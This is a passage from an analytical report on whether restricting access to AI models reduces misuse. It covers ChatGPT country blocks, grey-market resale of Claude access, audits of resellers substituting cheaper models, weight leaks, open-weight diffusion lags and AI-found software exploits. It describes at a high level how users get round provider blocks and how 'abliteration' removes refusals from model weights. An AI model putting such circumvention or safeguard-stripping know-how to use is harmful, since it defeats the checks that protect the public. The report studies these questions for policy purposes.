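The classifier was more accurate overall than two commercial detectors, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The journal papers are the most realistic test because the writers had used AI in their own way. But each group had 70 papers, so an error rate of 1.5% is about one paper.

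A classifier that misclassified foreign writers' English as ChatGPT's would make ChatGPT use look higher in China. Bao and colleagues checked for this error using preprints from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which should have been written without AI help. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged 2.4% of those from countries without access to ChatGPT and 2.0% of those from countries with access. On arXiv, it flagged 2.8% from countries without access and 4.5% from countries with access, so the errors there would make use look higher in the countries with access.

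By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 12.6% of all preprints. Correcting for the error rates in the table would reduce that share to roughly 10% or 11%. The classifier flagged 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries with access.

The paper's abstract reports "7.7% higher usage in restricted countries", which could mean 7.7 percentage points or 7.7% more than the rate elsewhere. It is probably percentage points. A rate 7.7% above 11.1% would be only 11.9%, and two groups with rates of 11.1% and 11.9% couldn't average 12.6%. The paper's regressions, which adjust for subject and month, also give their results in percentage points:

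| Use in countries without access, compared with countries with it | First ten weeks | Whole period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 | +2.2 |

Bao and colleagues analysed the first ten weeks separately because ChatGPT had no major public rival until February 2023. Neither difference in that column is statistically significant. Most of the apparent early effect in the arXiv figure could come from the classifier's higher rate of false alarms in countries with access. There was also very little use to reduce, since the share of preprints flagged in biology and medicine was barely above the false-alarm rate. These weeks therefore provide little evidence about whether the restriction worked.

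Chinese users later had a legal alternative, Baidu's Ernie Bot, which opened to the public at the end of August 2023. The gap had appeared before then, so Ernie Bot can't explain it. But the bot may have contributed to the estimates for the whole period, because Bao and colleagues can't rule out that some of the later writing came from other models.

### Whether demand was higher where access was restricted

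Use can be higher in a restricted country than in countries with access, even if the restriction works. Many scientists in China write papers in English, which isn't their first language, so they have more to gain from a tool that polishes their writing. Suppose that, without the restriction, scientists would have used ChatGPT for 30% of Chinese preprints. The observed rate was 22%, so the restriction would have prevented about a quarter of use, even though the rate in China was still well above that in countries with access.

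Bao and colleagues tested this objection by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, such as China and South Korea. They expected scientists in these countries to have a similar need for help with English. Use didn't differ significantly between countries with and without access in the first ten weeks, and over the whole period it was 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. Bao and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that the restrictions reduced use.

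This test weakens the objection but doesn't settle it. Demand depends on more than language, and scientists in China may be under more pressure to publish in English than those in South Korea, or have less money for human editors. If so, the restriction could have reduced use and still left China ahead.

The results are also hard to interpret because China produced more than 80% of the preprints from countries without access, and Russia and Iran produced nearly all the rest. When Bao and colleagues separated China from the others, use was highest in China, then in the other restricted countries, then in countries with access. The regressions use tens of thousands of preprints, so their margins of error look small, but those margins don't account for the possibility that China differs from other countries for reasons unrelated to access. The data include too few restricted countries to test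 that possibility well.

Difference-in-differences could help with this problem, but OpenAI had never served China, so there is no earlier period with access to compare with. Some other countries did gain access during the study, including Saudi Arabia in August 2023 and Egypt and Vietnam that November. If the restriction had held back use in these countries, use should have risen faster there after it ended than in countries whose access didn't change. But the countries that gained access contributed few preprints, so the estimate would be imprecise.

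The study shows convincingly that the restriction didn't keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science. Bao and colleagues attribute this to workarounds, including a market in accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through other countries. How much use the restriction prevented is unknown. The classifier also can't measure how often people used ChatGPT, so someone who paid a reseller to polish one abstract counts the same as someone who used it every day.

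### Why people who intend harm may respond differently

Bao and colleagues warn that scientists may be better at finding workarounds than other workers, or more motivated to do so. People who want to attack computer systems or make weapons differ from ordinary users in more ways, some of which make them more likely to get around a block and others less likely.

Some attackers would probably get round a country block more easily than a scientist would, because professional cybercriminals already hide their location and may know where to buy stolen accounts. Others might give up sooner. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that restrictions can discourage casual users even when they don't stop professionals, and people with a passing interest in causing harm may respond similarly.

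The risk of being noticed also differs between ordinary users and attackers. A scientist who uses a VPN to polish an abstract gives the provider little reason to look at the account, and the worst likely outcome is losing it. Someone planning an attack may need many sessions of suspicious requests, each of which could trigger a review. A reseller or VPN company may also keep records that could identify the attacker. These risks could deter some attackers from using a hosted model, or lead them to choose a model that nobody monitors.

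An average over all users can't show which of these effects is larger. Suppose that a block covers 100,000 users, of whom 100 intend harm, and that 60% of the other users get round it. The share of all users who get round it is 59.9% if none of the 100 do and 60.0% if all of them do. A survey of users would be unlikely to detect this difference, even though the block keeps the model from all 100 in the first case and from none of them in the second.

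Italy's ban and OpenAI's list of countries both depended on where a user appeared to be, which a VPN can change. A VPN can't bypass a refusal that applies to every member of the public, a list of approved organisations such as Project Glasswing's, or a suspension for all customers such as Anthropic's in June 2026. The ChatGPT studies are therefore a reason to doubt country blocks, but they provide much less evidence about vetted access.

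A provider could learn more about attackers from its own records. It could start with accounts it had flagged for misuse before a block and look for signs that the same people returned, such as the same payment card or the same unusual code. This would give only a minimum figure for circumvention, because it would miss people who hid their identity well or moved to another service.

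## Enforcement, evasion and the resale of access

When a provider tightens a block without changing whom it is meant to exclude, a change in the rule can't explain any difference between the periods before and after. Comparing the two periods still mixes the effects of enforcement and possession, because tighter blocking also takes the model away from some people.

### Three changes by OpenAI and Anthropic

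In June 2024 OpenAI emailed customers whose traffic came partly from countries it didn't serve. In the email, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*, OpenAI announced "additional measures" to block such traffic from 9 July. The email concerned the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described this as enforcing an existing policy, so it is a fairly clear case of enforcement tightening while the rule stayed the same.

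The warnings also reached people outside the blocked countries. In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that customer support eventually blamed the warning on the small part of an app's traffic, probably about 5%, that came from China, Hong Kong and Macau. unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints from users who said they were in Ukraine, Spain and Switzerland, where OpenAI offered its services. Some may unknowingly have had customers in blocked countries, and in other cases OpenAI may have made a mistake. Stricter enforcement can therefore threaten access for people the rule allows to use the service.

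In September 2025, Anthropic changed its rule on who could use Claude, although the change is often grouped with enforcement. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the company's regional ban to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Earlier that year, according to Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, Anthropic still allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in supported countries to use Claude. The new rule could therefore put a subsidiary in breach of the terms even if its behaviour had not changed. A before-and-after comparison would combine the effects of the new rule with those of any extra enforcement.

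The identity checks that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 did not change the regional rule. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that some users have to show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that this applied to a "small number of cases". Anthropic decides whom to check, partly through what it calls platform integrity checks. Users who face a check probably differed from other users beforehand, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show the effect of the checks.

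### What is known about use afterwards

Neither company appears to have published figures on usage in unsupported regions before and after these changes, and no outside study seems to have provided them.

The study of scientific abstracts by Bao and colleagues mentions OpenAI's July 2024 step, but its data end in March 2024. Later data would add only a little evidence about the step's effect, because the new blocking targeted API traffic, while many scientists probably polished their abstracts on the ChatGPT website. The classifier was also trained to spot the vocabulary of early versions of ChatGPT, which later models may not share.

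Some of the blocked developers also had alternatives. BNN Bloomberg reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with their own models, invited them to switch. According to Qian, Microsoft's cloud service was still supplying OpenAI's models to business customers in China in 2025, from data centres abroad. If OpenAI's records showed less Chinese traffic after July 2024, some of the missing users might still have had access to the same models through Microsoft.

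The available evidence on the September 2025 change concerns Anthropic's revenue and individual companies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) noted that an Anthropic executive had discussed the likely effect on revenue. By July 2026, companies including ByteDance and Ant Financial had reportedly kept access by indirect routes, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules. If those reports are right, some companies covered by the wider ban kept access, but the reports don't show how many others stopped using Claude because of it.

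On its page about identity checks, Anthropic doesn't report how many users faced a check, passed it or left. The number who failed would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic says people can fail over a blurry photo or an expired document and most of them succeed when they try again.

### The market for resold access

People who can't or won't buy AI access from a provider can buy it from a reseller, whose servers pass their requests to the provider and return the answers. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations, and researchers call them relays or shadow APIs. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated services that sell access to Claude in China. The services' customers included professors, students, programmers and hobbyists.

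Resellers usually charged one yuan, about 14 cents at the exchange rate in Qian's earlier article, for an amount of use that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Some charged a tenth or even a twentieth of the official price. Qian relied on informal conversations, public discussions and desk research, and didn't collect prices systematically, so the investigation is good evidence that such offers were common but weaker evidence of the average price.

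Most participants do only one part of the work, such as supplying accounts or running the website that customers use. A provider can close one reseller's accounts, but the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can start within hours.

Qian argues that each new control has produced a matching form of evasion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* goes further, saying her research suggests that the controls produced evasion instead of reducing unauthorised access. Qian's investigation shows that the market survived, but she didn't measure how many people used it. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the market had expanded rapidly, but this doesn't settle whether the controls reduced unauthorised access either.

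Resale can grow while total use falls. Suppose 80 people reach a blocked model directly through a VPN and 20 through resellers. After the provider adds identity checks, 30 still get in directly and 50 use resellers. The resale market has grown by 150%, but the number of users has fallen from 100 to 80.

Some resale would also exist without any block. Willison (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, which found that many buyers just wanted a lower price. Buyers in countries where the models are sold openly have the same motive. Counting every reseller's customer as evading a restriction would therefore overstate evasion.

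### How blocked access can cost less than official access

Enforcement usually makes illegal goods such as drugs more expensive, because sellers must cover the cost of hiding and the risk of getting caught. Part of the market for Claude in China fitted this pattern. In 2025 Qian found an official Claude Pro subscription on sale there for the equivalent of $27 a month, including a VPN, when Anthropic charged $20. But a subscription through a mirror site, a seller's own website that stands in for Anthropic's, cost $9.

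Qian describes three ways resellers can charge so little. They may get access cheaply by exploiting discounts, free credit and flat-rate subscriptions, or by committing payment fraud. They may answer some requests with a cheaper model and label it as the expensive one. They may also sell records of customers' prompts and the model's responses, which can help train other models, including by distillation. Several Chinese developers said the real profit came from these sales, but Qian could not verify that resellers systematically sell such records.

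The invented figures below show how these savings add up. Each row gives the reseller's cost for usage that sells for $1 at the official price.

| The reseller's method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pays the official price, plus 10 cents to get round the block | $1.10 |
| Gets the same supply for 30 cents through discounts or fraud | $0.40 |
| Also answers half the requests with a model that costs 4 cents | $0.22 |
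| Also sells customers' data for 8 cents | $0.14 |

If stricter enforcement doubled the cost of a genuine answer from 40 to 80 cents, the reseller could raise its price. It could also keep charging 14 cents and reduce the share of genuine answers from 50% to about 24%, which would bring its average cost back to 22 cents before counting revenue from data sales. Enforcement would then have roughly halved the share of answers that customers get from the restricted model without changing the advertised price.

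Qian's 2025 article and 2026 investigation both gave the usual price in China as one yuan per dollar, so it stayed the same through both of Anthropic's changes. The changes may have achieved nothing, which is what a steady price might suggest for an ordinary illegal good. But the price could also have held steady because resellers delivered less of the real model, or because cheaper fraud offset more expensive evasion.

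A falling resale price is also hard to interpret. Resellers might charge less because customers have learned that the product is often fake, or because better enforcement has driven away everyone who insisted on the genuine model.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested resellers' claims in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They searched the code from papers at two 2024 AI conferences for requests sent to resellers. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used at least one reseller. They traced the resellers' addresses to other projects and found 17 resellers in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular resellers, buying access to eight models from each.

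Zhang and colleagues' main test was fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 purchased models (45.8%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. For another three (12.5%), the closest match was the right model, but the answers were unusually far from its known answers. When they tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of dishonest ones.

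A second test checked whether a reseller's answers could plausibly have come from the same source as the official ones. It missed more substitutions (18.7%) than fingerprinting did, but the results of the two methods broadly agreed.

A model that fails a fingerprint test isn't always worse than the one advertised. In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model. Fingerprints are also less reliable for identifying the substitute than for detecting a substitution. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 matched a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would probably have scored much lower, so the substitute may have been something else.

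Zhang and colleagues also compared the resellers' accuracy with that of the official services. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

| Reseller | Mathematics and science questions | Medical and legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| E | 2.6 | 15.7 |
| H | 6.5 | 14.8 |

The largest gap was on medical questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when bought officially and about 37% from each of the three resellers tested. The model passed the fingerprint test at all three, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model with less computing time to reason. Qian and Tom's Hardware both cite the result as evidence of swapped models, and both say that the researchers audited all 17 services, although only three were tested. The three scores are so similar that the resellers may have shared a supplier, in which case the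 scores are closer to one observation than three.

A newer audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It compared their answers to factual questions with answers collected from the official services at the same time. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

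Zhang and colleagues concluded that price does not indicate quality, but their analysis had only 24 data points and a wide margin of error. The results of the two audits are compatible with a modest link between low prices and unfaithful service. Neither sample was random. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States and excluded resellers without an English website, so their results may not apply to the services that most Chinese customers use.

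Five of the 20 resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. (Tokens are short pieces of text, and providers measure and charge for use by the token.) Wu and colleagues could check charges at six resellers, one of which charged for the extra tokens. Such charges can reduce or cancel out a discount. If a reseller charges 14% of the official price per token but bills a 1,000-token request as 5,200 tokens, the customer pays about 73% of the official price for that input.

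These audits help measure who has a restricted capability, because a customer who pays for Claude and gets a weaker model doesn't have Claude's capability. Counting customers therefore overstates possession. The difference may be greatest on hard tasks. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" matched a small open-weight model that was almost as accurate as the real GPT-4o-mini on science questions (42.9% against 44.6%) but much less accurate on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%). Someone who wanted help with a difficult attack would probably lose more from such a swap than someone who wanted an email polished.

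### What resale does to monitoring

Customers who do get the genuine model are harder for its provider to identify. But a genuine Claude request still runs on a system that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners controls, so filters that examine each request can still work. Qian writes that the reseller, rather than the American company, controls the computers that run the model for these users, but this is true only of substituted models.

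When access is resold, the provider can no longer link each request to a person. A reseller's account may contain many people's requests, and one person's requests may be spread over several accounts. This weakens reviews that look for patterns over time, and closing an account may have little effect on the person responsible. If stricter checks push someone from a personal account to a reseller without interrupting their access, the effects of enforcement include any extra harm they can do because nobody traces them.

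Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a programmer in China, though her investigation gives no example of this. A terrorist who used them would also risk leaving a record with the reseller.

### Why recorded misuse can rise while misuse falls

Providers often report how many violating accounts they have found. This number depends on how much misuse there is and how much of it they detect:

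recorded cases = actual cases × share detected

Suppose that 1,000 accounts are misusing a model and the provider detects 10% of them. The provider then improves its monitoring, which deters some people. Now only 600 accounts are misusing the model, but the provider detects 40% of them.

| Situation | Accounts misusing the model | Share detected | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
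| After better monitoring | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Alternative: misuse moves to resellers | 1,200 | 5% | 60 |

Misuse has fallen by 40%, while recorded cases have risen by 140%. The rise alone does not prove that the policy failed, as a critic could claim, or that monitoring was needed, as the provider could claim. The last row shows the reverse, where misuse has grown but the provider records fewer cases because resellers hide more of it.

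A rule change can also alter the count, as Anthropic's did in September 2025 by making some existing customers violators. The count also depends on the unit. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic identified roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese AI companies in February 2026, and Qian quotes Anthropic as saying that a single network had managed more than 20,000 accounts. The number of people or organisations behind such accounts could be far smaller than the number of accounts, or larger if each account served many customers.

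### Measures that depend less on detection

A provider can estimate its detection rate by having testers misuse the model from accounts that the monitoring staff don't know about. If the staff catch 40 of 100 test accounts and have recorded 240 real cases of misuse, the provider can estimate that there were about 600 in total. This works only if the testers behave like real offenders. If they are easier to catch, the provider will overestimate its detection rate and underestimate misuse.

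The overlap between two separate methods of detection can be used to estimate the total number of offending accounts, including those neither method found. Suppose that automatic alarms find 150 accounts, and investigators working from other evidence find 120, 30 of which the alarms also found. The alarms therefore caught a quarter of the investigators' cases. If they also caught a quarter of all cases, the total is 150 divided by one quarter, or 600. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both methods catch mostly careless offenders, because the two lists will overlap heavily and both will miss the careful ones.

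Random audits do not rely on alarms. Each month, reviewers examine a random sample of accounts with the same thoroughness, whether or not anything looks suspicious. But misuse is rare, and if 600 of a million accounts are misusing a model, a sample of 10,000 would contain about six of them. The provider could sample more heavily from high-risk groups and weight the results to represent all accounts, but the reviewers would still miss misuse that looks innocent.

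Providers could also run last year's detection program on this year's traffic, so that improvements to the program would not raise the count. But the count might fall because offenders had learned to evade the old program.

Outside researchers can learn about evasion by buying from a fixed list of resellers every month and estimating the share of answers that come from the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a method for estimating this share when a reseller mixes models. Dividing the advertised price by the share gives the price of genuine access. In the invented example, the advertised price stayed at 14 cents, but the price of genuine access rose from 28 cents to about 59. This increase correctly shows that enforcement had an effect.

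Researchers would need to repeat the purchases often. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had switched between suspicious and unsuspicious. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found had closed by the time they finished their paper. A study that followed only the resellers still open could miss those that enforcement had closed. Researchers would also be paying the resellers they study, and Zhang and colleagues kept their audit short partly to avoid supporting the market.

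Regional figures provide a cruder test. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and suggests that users connecting from China account for part of this. Singapore is also rich and has many technology companies, so its high ranking is weak evidence of use from China. But if the identity checks excluded many Chinese users, use in Singapore should have fallen relative to similar places after April. Researchers could test this if Anthropic published monthly figures, although a fall could also mean that users had moved to resellers elsewhere.

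## How copying changes the analysis

Someone who resells access to a genuine restricted model depends on the provider's computers, so the provider can end the supply by closing the accounts the reseller uses. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can run the model without the provider and make more copies for other people.

If the police seize 990 of the 1,000 illegal guns in a city, at most ten people can carry one at the same time. But if 1,000 people have a model's weights and the authorities delete 990 of the copies, anyone who wants the model can still get it from one of the other ten people, who keep their own copies when they share. Deleting copies therefore hardly changes who can have the capability until almost none are left or nobody will share them.

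A copy is useless without a computer that can run it, and the supply of computers is limited. The largest open-weight models need servers that few people own but that are cheap to rent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran long simulated attacks that used up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run costs $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

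### Weights, outputs and credentials

People can copy a model's weights, its outputs or the credentials for an account that uses it. The developer keeps a different amount of control in each case.

| What someone copies | What they get | What the developer can still do | Whom the authorities can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, permanently | Nothing to that copy | Websites that host it, companies that sell its use, people known to have it |
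| Outputs, for distillation | Part of the capability, in another model | Close the accounts that collect outputs | The company that trains the new model, if it is in their jurisdiction |
| Account credentials | Use of the hosted model until someone notices | Cancel the credentials and review past requests | The thief or reseller, with the help of the provider's records |

Weights are the most serious loss because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, by "abliteration", a technique that edits the weights to suppress refusals. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Developers of closed models therefore spend a lot on keeping their weights secret. Anthropic has postponed the initial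 training of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January, partly to protect the weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident caused the delay.

Distillation copies less, because the new model can learn only from the answers its developer has collected. AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. This may be because hosted models refuse most requests for exploits, so anyone who collects their answers gets few examples of exploit writing to train on. If so, refusals limit what people can copy as well as what they can do directly. Kimi K3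 could also be weak at exploits because Moonshot concentrated on other skills.

A provider that discovers someone using its model to train another through distillation can stop further collection of outputs, but it can't remove what the other model has already learned. Stolen credentials are easier to deal with, because the provider can cancel them and end the thief's access to the model. The thief still keeps anything the model has already produced, which could include a working exploit that other people can copy.

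### The chance of a leak

Suppose 50 organisations hold a model's weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them that year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

| Organisations holding the weights | Chance of a leak within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
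| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |

If each of 50 gun owners had a 1% yearly chance of having a gun stolen, thieves would get one gun every two years on average. A single leak of a model's weights could supply everyone who wanted them, because the weights can be copied.

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent and that every organisation has the same risk. If all 50 organisations relied on the same security software, one flaw could expose many of them at once. Leaks would then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be below 39%. The organisations also won't be equally careful. If 49 of them had a risk of 0.1% and the last had a risk of 30%, the chance of a leak would be about 33%, nearly all of it due to the last one.

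None of this applies to partners who only use a hosted model, such as the members of Project Glasswing, because they never receive the weights. When Anthropic extended Glasswing, it created more accounts that someone could steal or misuse, but no more copies of the weights.

The same 1% risk has much milder consequences for accounts. With 50 partners, there is again a 39% chance that a thief gets into at least one account in a year. If the provider takes ten days on average to notice and close a stolen account, thieves would have access for an average of 50 × 1% × 10 = 5 days a year in total. A determined attacker could do a lot in that time, but the provider would have a record of every request.

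### Delay instead of scarcity

A capability can spread without a leak or theft, because other developers build models that have it and some publish the weights. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its first appearance in one that can be freely copied. After this lag, people excluded from the restricted model have a substitute that is about as good, and the restricted model's marginal risk falls towards zero.

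Suppose a restriction prevents ten successful attacks a month for five months, until an equally capable open-weight model appears. It prevents 50 attacks in total. An evaluator who studied the first three months and assumed that the effect would last all year would estimate 120.

A developer that restricts each new model may keep its newest capabilities out of general use for as long as it stays ahead, but any particular capability stays scarce only until others reproduce it.

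Several organisations have estimated this lag, mostly by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as the best open-weight one. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that the leading open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, about the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months.

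AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

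Two newer estimates use different indexes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
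| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI and Barry used different tests and models, so the cyber lag may not have grown between July and October. But the table does suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for such tasks when it came out.

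The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer restricts a model to vetted partners in April and releases a similar one to the public in June, a lag counted from June will be two months too short for judging the restriction.

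The gap between models can vary widely from skill to skill, so a single figure can mislead. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 beat several Claude models at detecting a common flaw in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. Drew Dennison of Semgrep, the security company that ran the test, stressed that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos at turning such flaws into working exploits.

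That changed within weeks, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and planned to publish its weights about two weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The launch came about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected many other companies to need six to twelve months to develop such models. But the tests cover flaws in only one part of one browser, and GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind on Barry's broader index.

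AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that does well in them might fail against a well-protected company. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so they give no basis for estimating how quickly dangerous biological capabilities spread.

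### What defenders do with the time

A delay of a few months can prevent a lot of harm or almost none. Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have it can repair 100 a month. Once attackers have the model too, they exploit 2% of the flaws still open at the start of each month.

If everyone gets the model at once, 600 flaws are open in the first month, 500 in the second and so on, and attackers cause 42 incidents before defenders finish fixing them. The table compares this with a restriction that keeps the model from attackers for four months.

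| What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No restriction: attackers and defenders start together | 42 |
| Four-month delay: defenders make repairs throughout | 6 |
| Four-month delay: defenders start repairs only when attackers get the model | 42 |
| Four-month delay: half the flaws are in software whose makers had no early access | 24 |

In the third row, the delay postpones the harm by four months but prevents none of it. The fourth row shows why it matters who gets vetted access, because defenders without it can't make use of the delay.

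At least one defender used its early access well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 security flaws in one release with help from Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a later release fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla doesn't estimate how many of these flaws attackers would have exploited.

Z.ai also used the time before it published GLM-5.3's weights to notify open-source projects of flaws in their code. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports the company's claim that it and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Only 53 were public at the launch, when Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects. Two weeks is very little time for volunteers to repair hundreds of serious flaws.

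Repairing a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the update. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a repair in its public code and learn where the flaw is before the updated browser reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such repairs to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits let a website steal files from anyone who visited it.

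Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI notified it, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying the same method on Chrome, but it failed. In the hypothetical example, if users received each repair two months late, 400 flaws would still be open when attackers got the model. There would then be 20 incidents after the four-month delay instead of 6.

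### One release reaches everyone at once

During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, researchers could compare Italy with countries that kept the service. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them on the same day, so no country can serve as a comparison.

That leaves only before-and-after comparisons at the national level, which are easily confounded. In October 2026, several weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so many serious flaws became public that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats that month as when the cyber risks of AI began to appear. But OpenAI had also started to release GPT-6 Astra in September, and defenders were using several models to search for flaws. A rise in published flaws may mean that attackers are more dangerous or that defenders are finding more flaws.

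Copying also undermines comparisons between countries with different laws. Suppose France bans possession of a certain model and Italy doesn't. Before the ban, French attackers carried out 100 attacks a year with it, of which 20 hit France, 20 hit Italy and 60 hit other countries. If the ban halves the attacks on each country, France and Italy both suffer ten fewer a year. A difference-in-differences estimate would subtract one fall from the other and give an effect of zero, although the ban prevented 50 attacks a year.

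A researcher could also overestimate the ban's effect by counting downloads from French websites. If French attackers got their copies from Italian websites instead, those downloads would fall sharply, but the ban would achieve little.

### What happened when governments and publishers fought file sharing

The music and publishing industries have dealt with easily copied files for much longer, and some of the research on this had good comparison groups. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland to study a Swedish law of April 2009 that increased the risk of being caught for illegal file sharing. In the first six months, internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because the authorities did little to enforce the law.

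The early effect must have come from fear of punishment, since the law didn't delete anyone's music. The effect faded when that fear turned out to be exaggerated. A researcher with only the first six months of data would have concluded that the law worked well.

Reimers (2016), in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, studied a different kind of enforcement, in which a company searches the internet for illegal copies of particular books and gets websites to remove them. This protection raised legal e-book sales by at least 14% and had no clear effect on sales of printed books. Removing some copies can therefore change people's behaviour even when others survive, presumably because many readers won't search for long.

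These results suggest that removing a dangerous model from the main download sites would reduce casual use, but they give less reason to expect that it would stop serious attackers. A publisher benefits whenever an ordinary reader gives up looking for a pirated copy and buys the book, but a determined attacker will keep looking and needs only one copy. Music listeners also had a legal product that was just as good, whereas an attacker's legal alternative to an unrestricted model is one that refuses their requests.

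### Banning possession of a model

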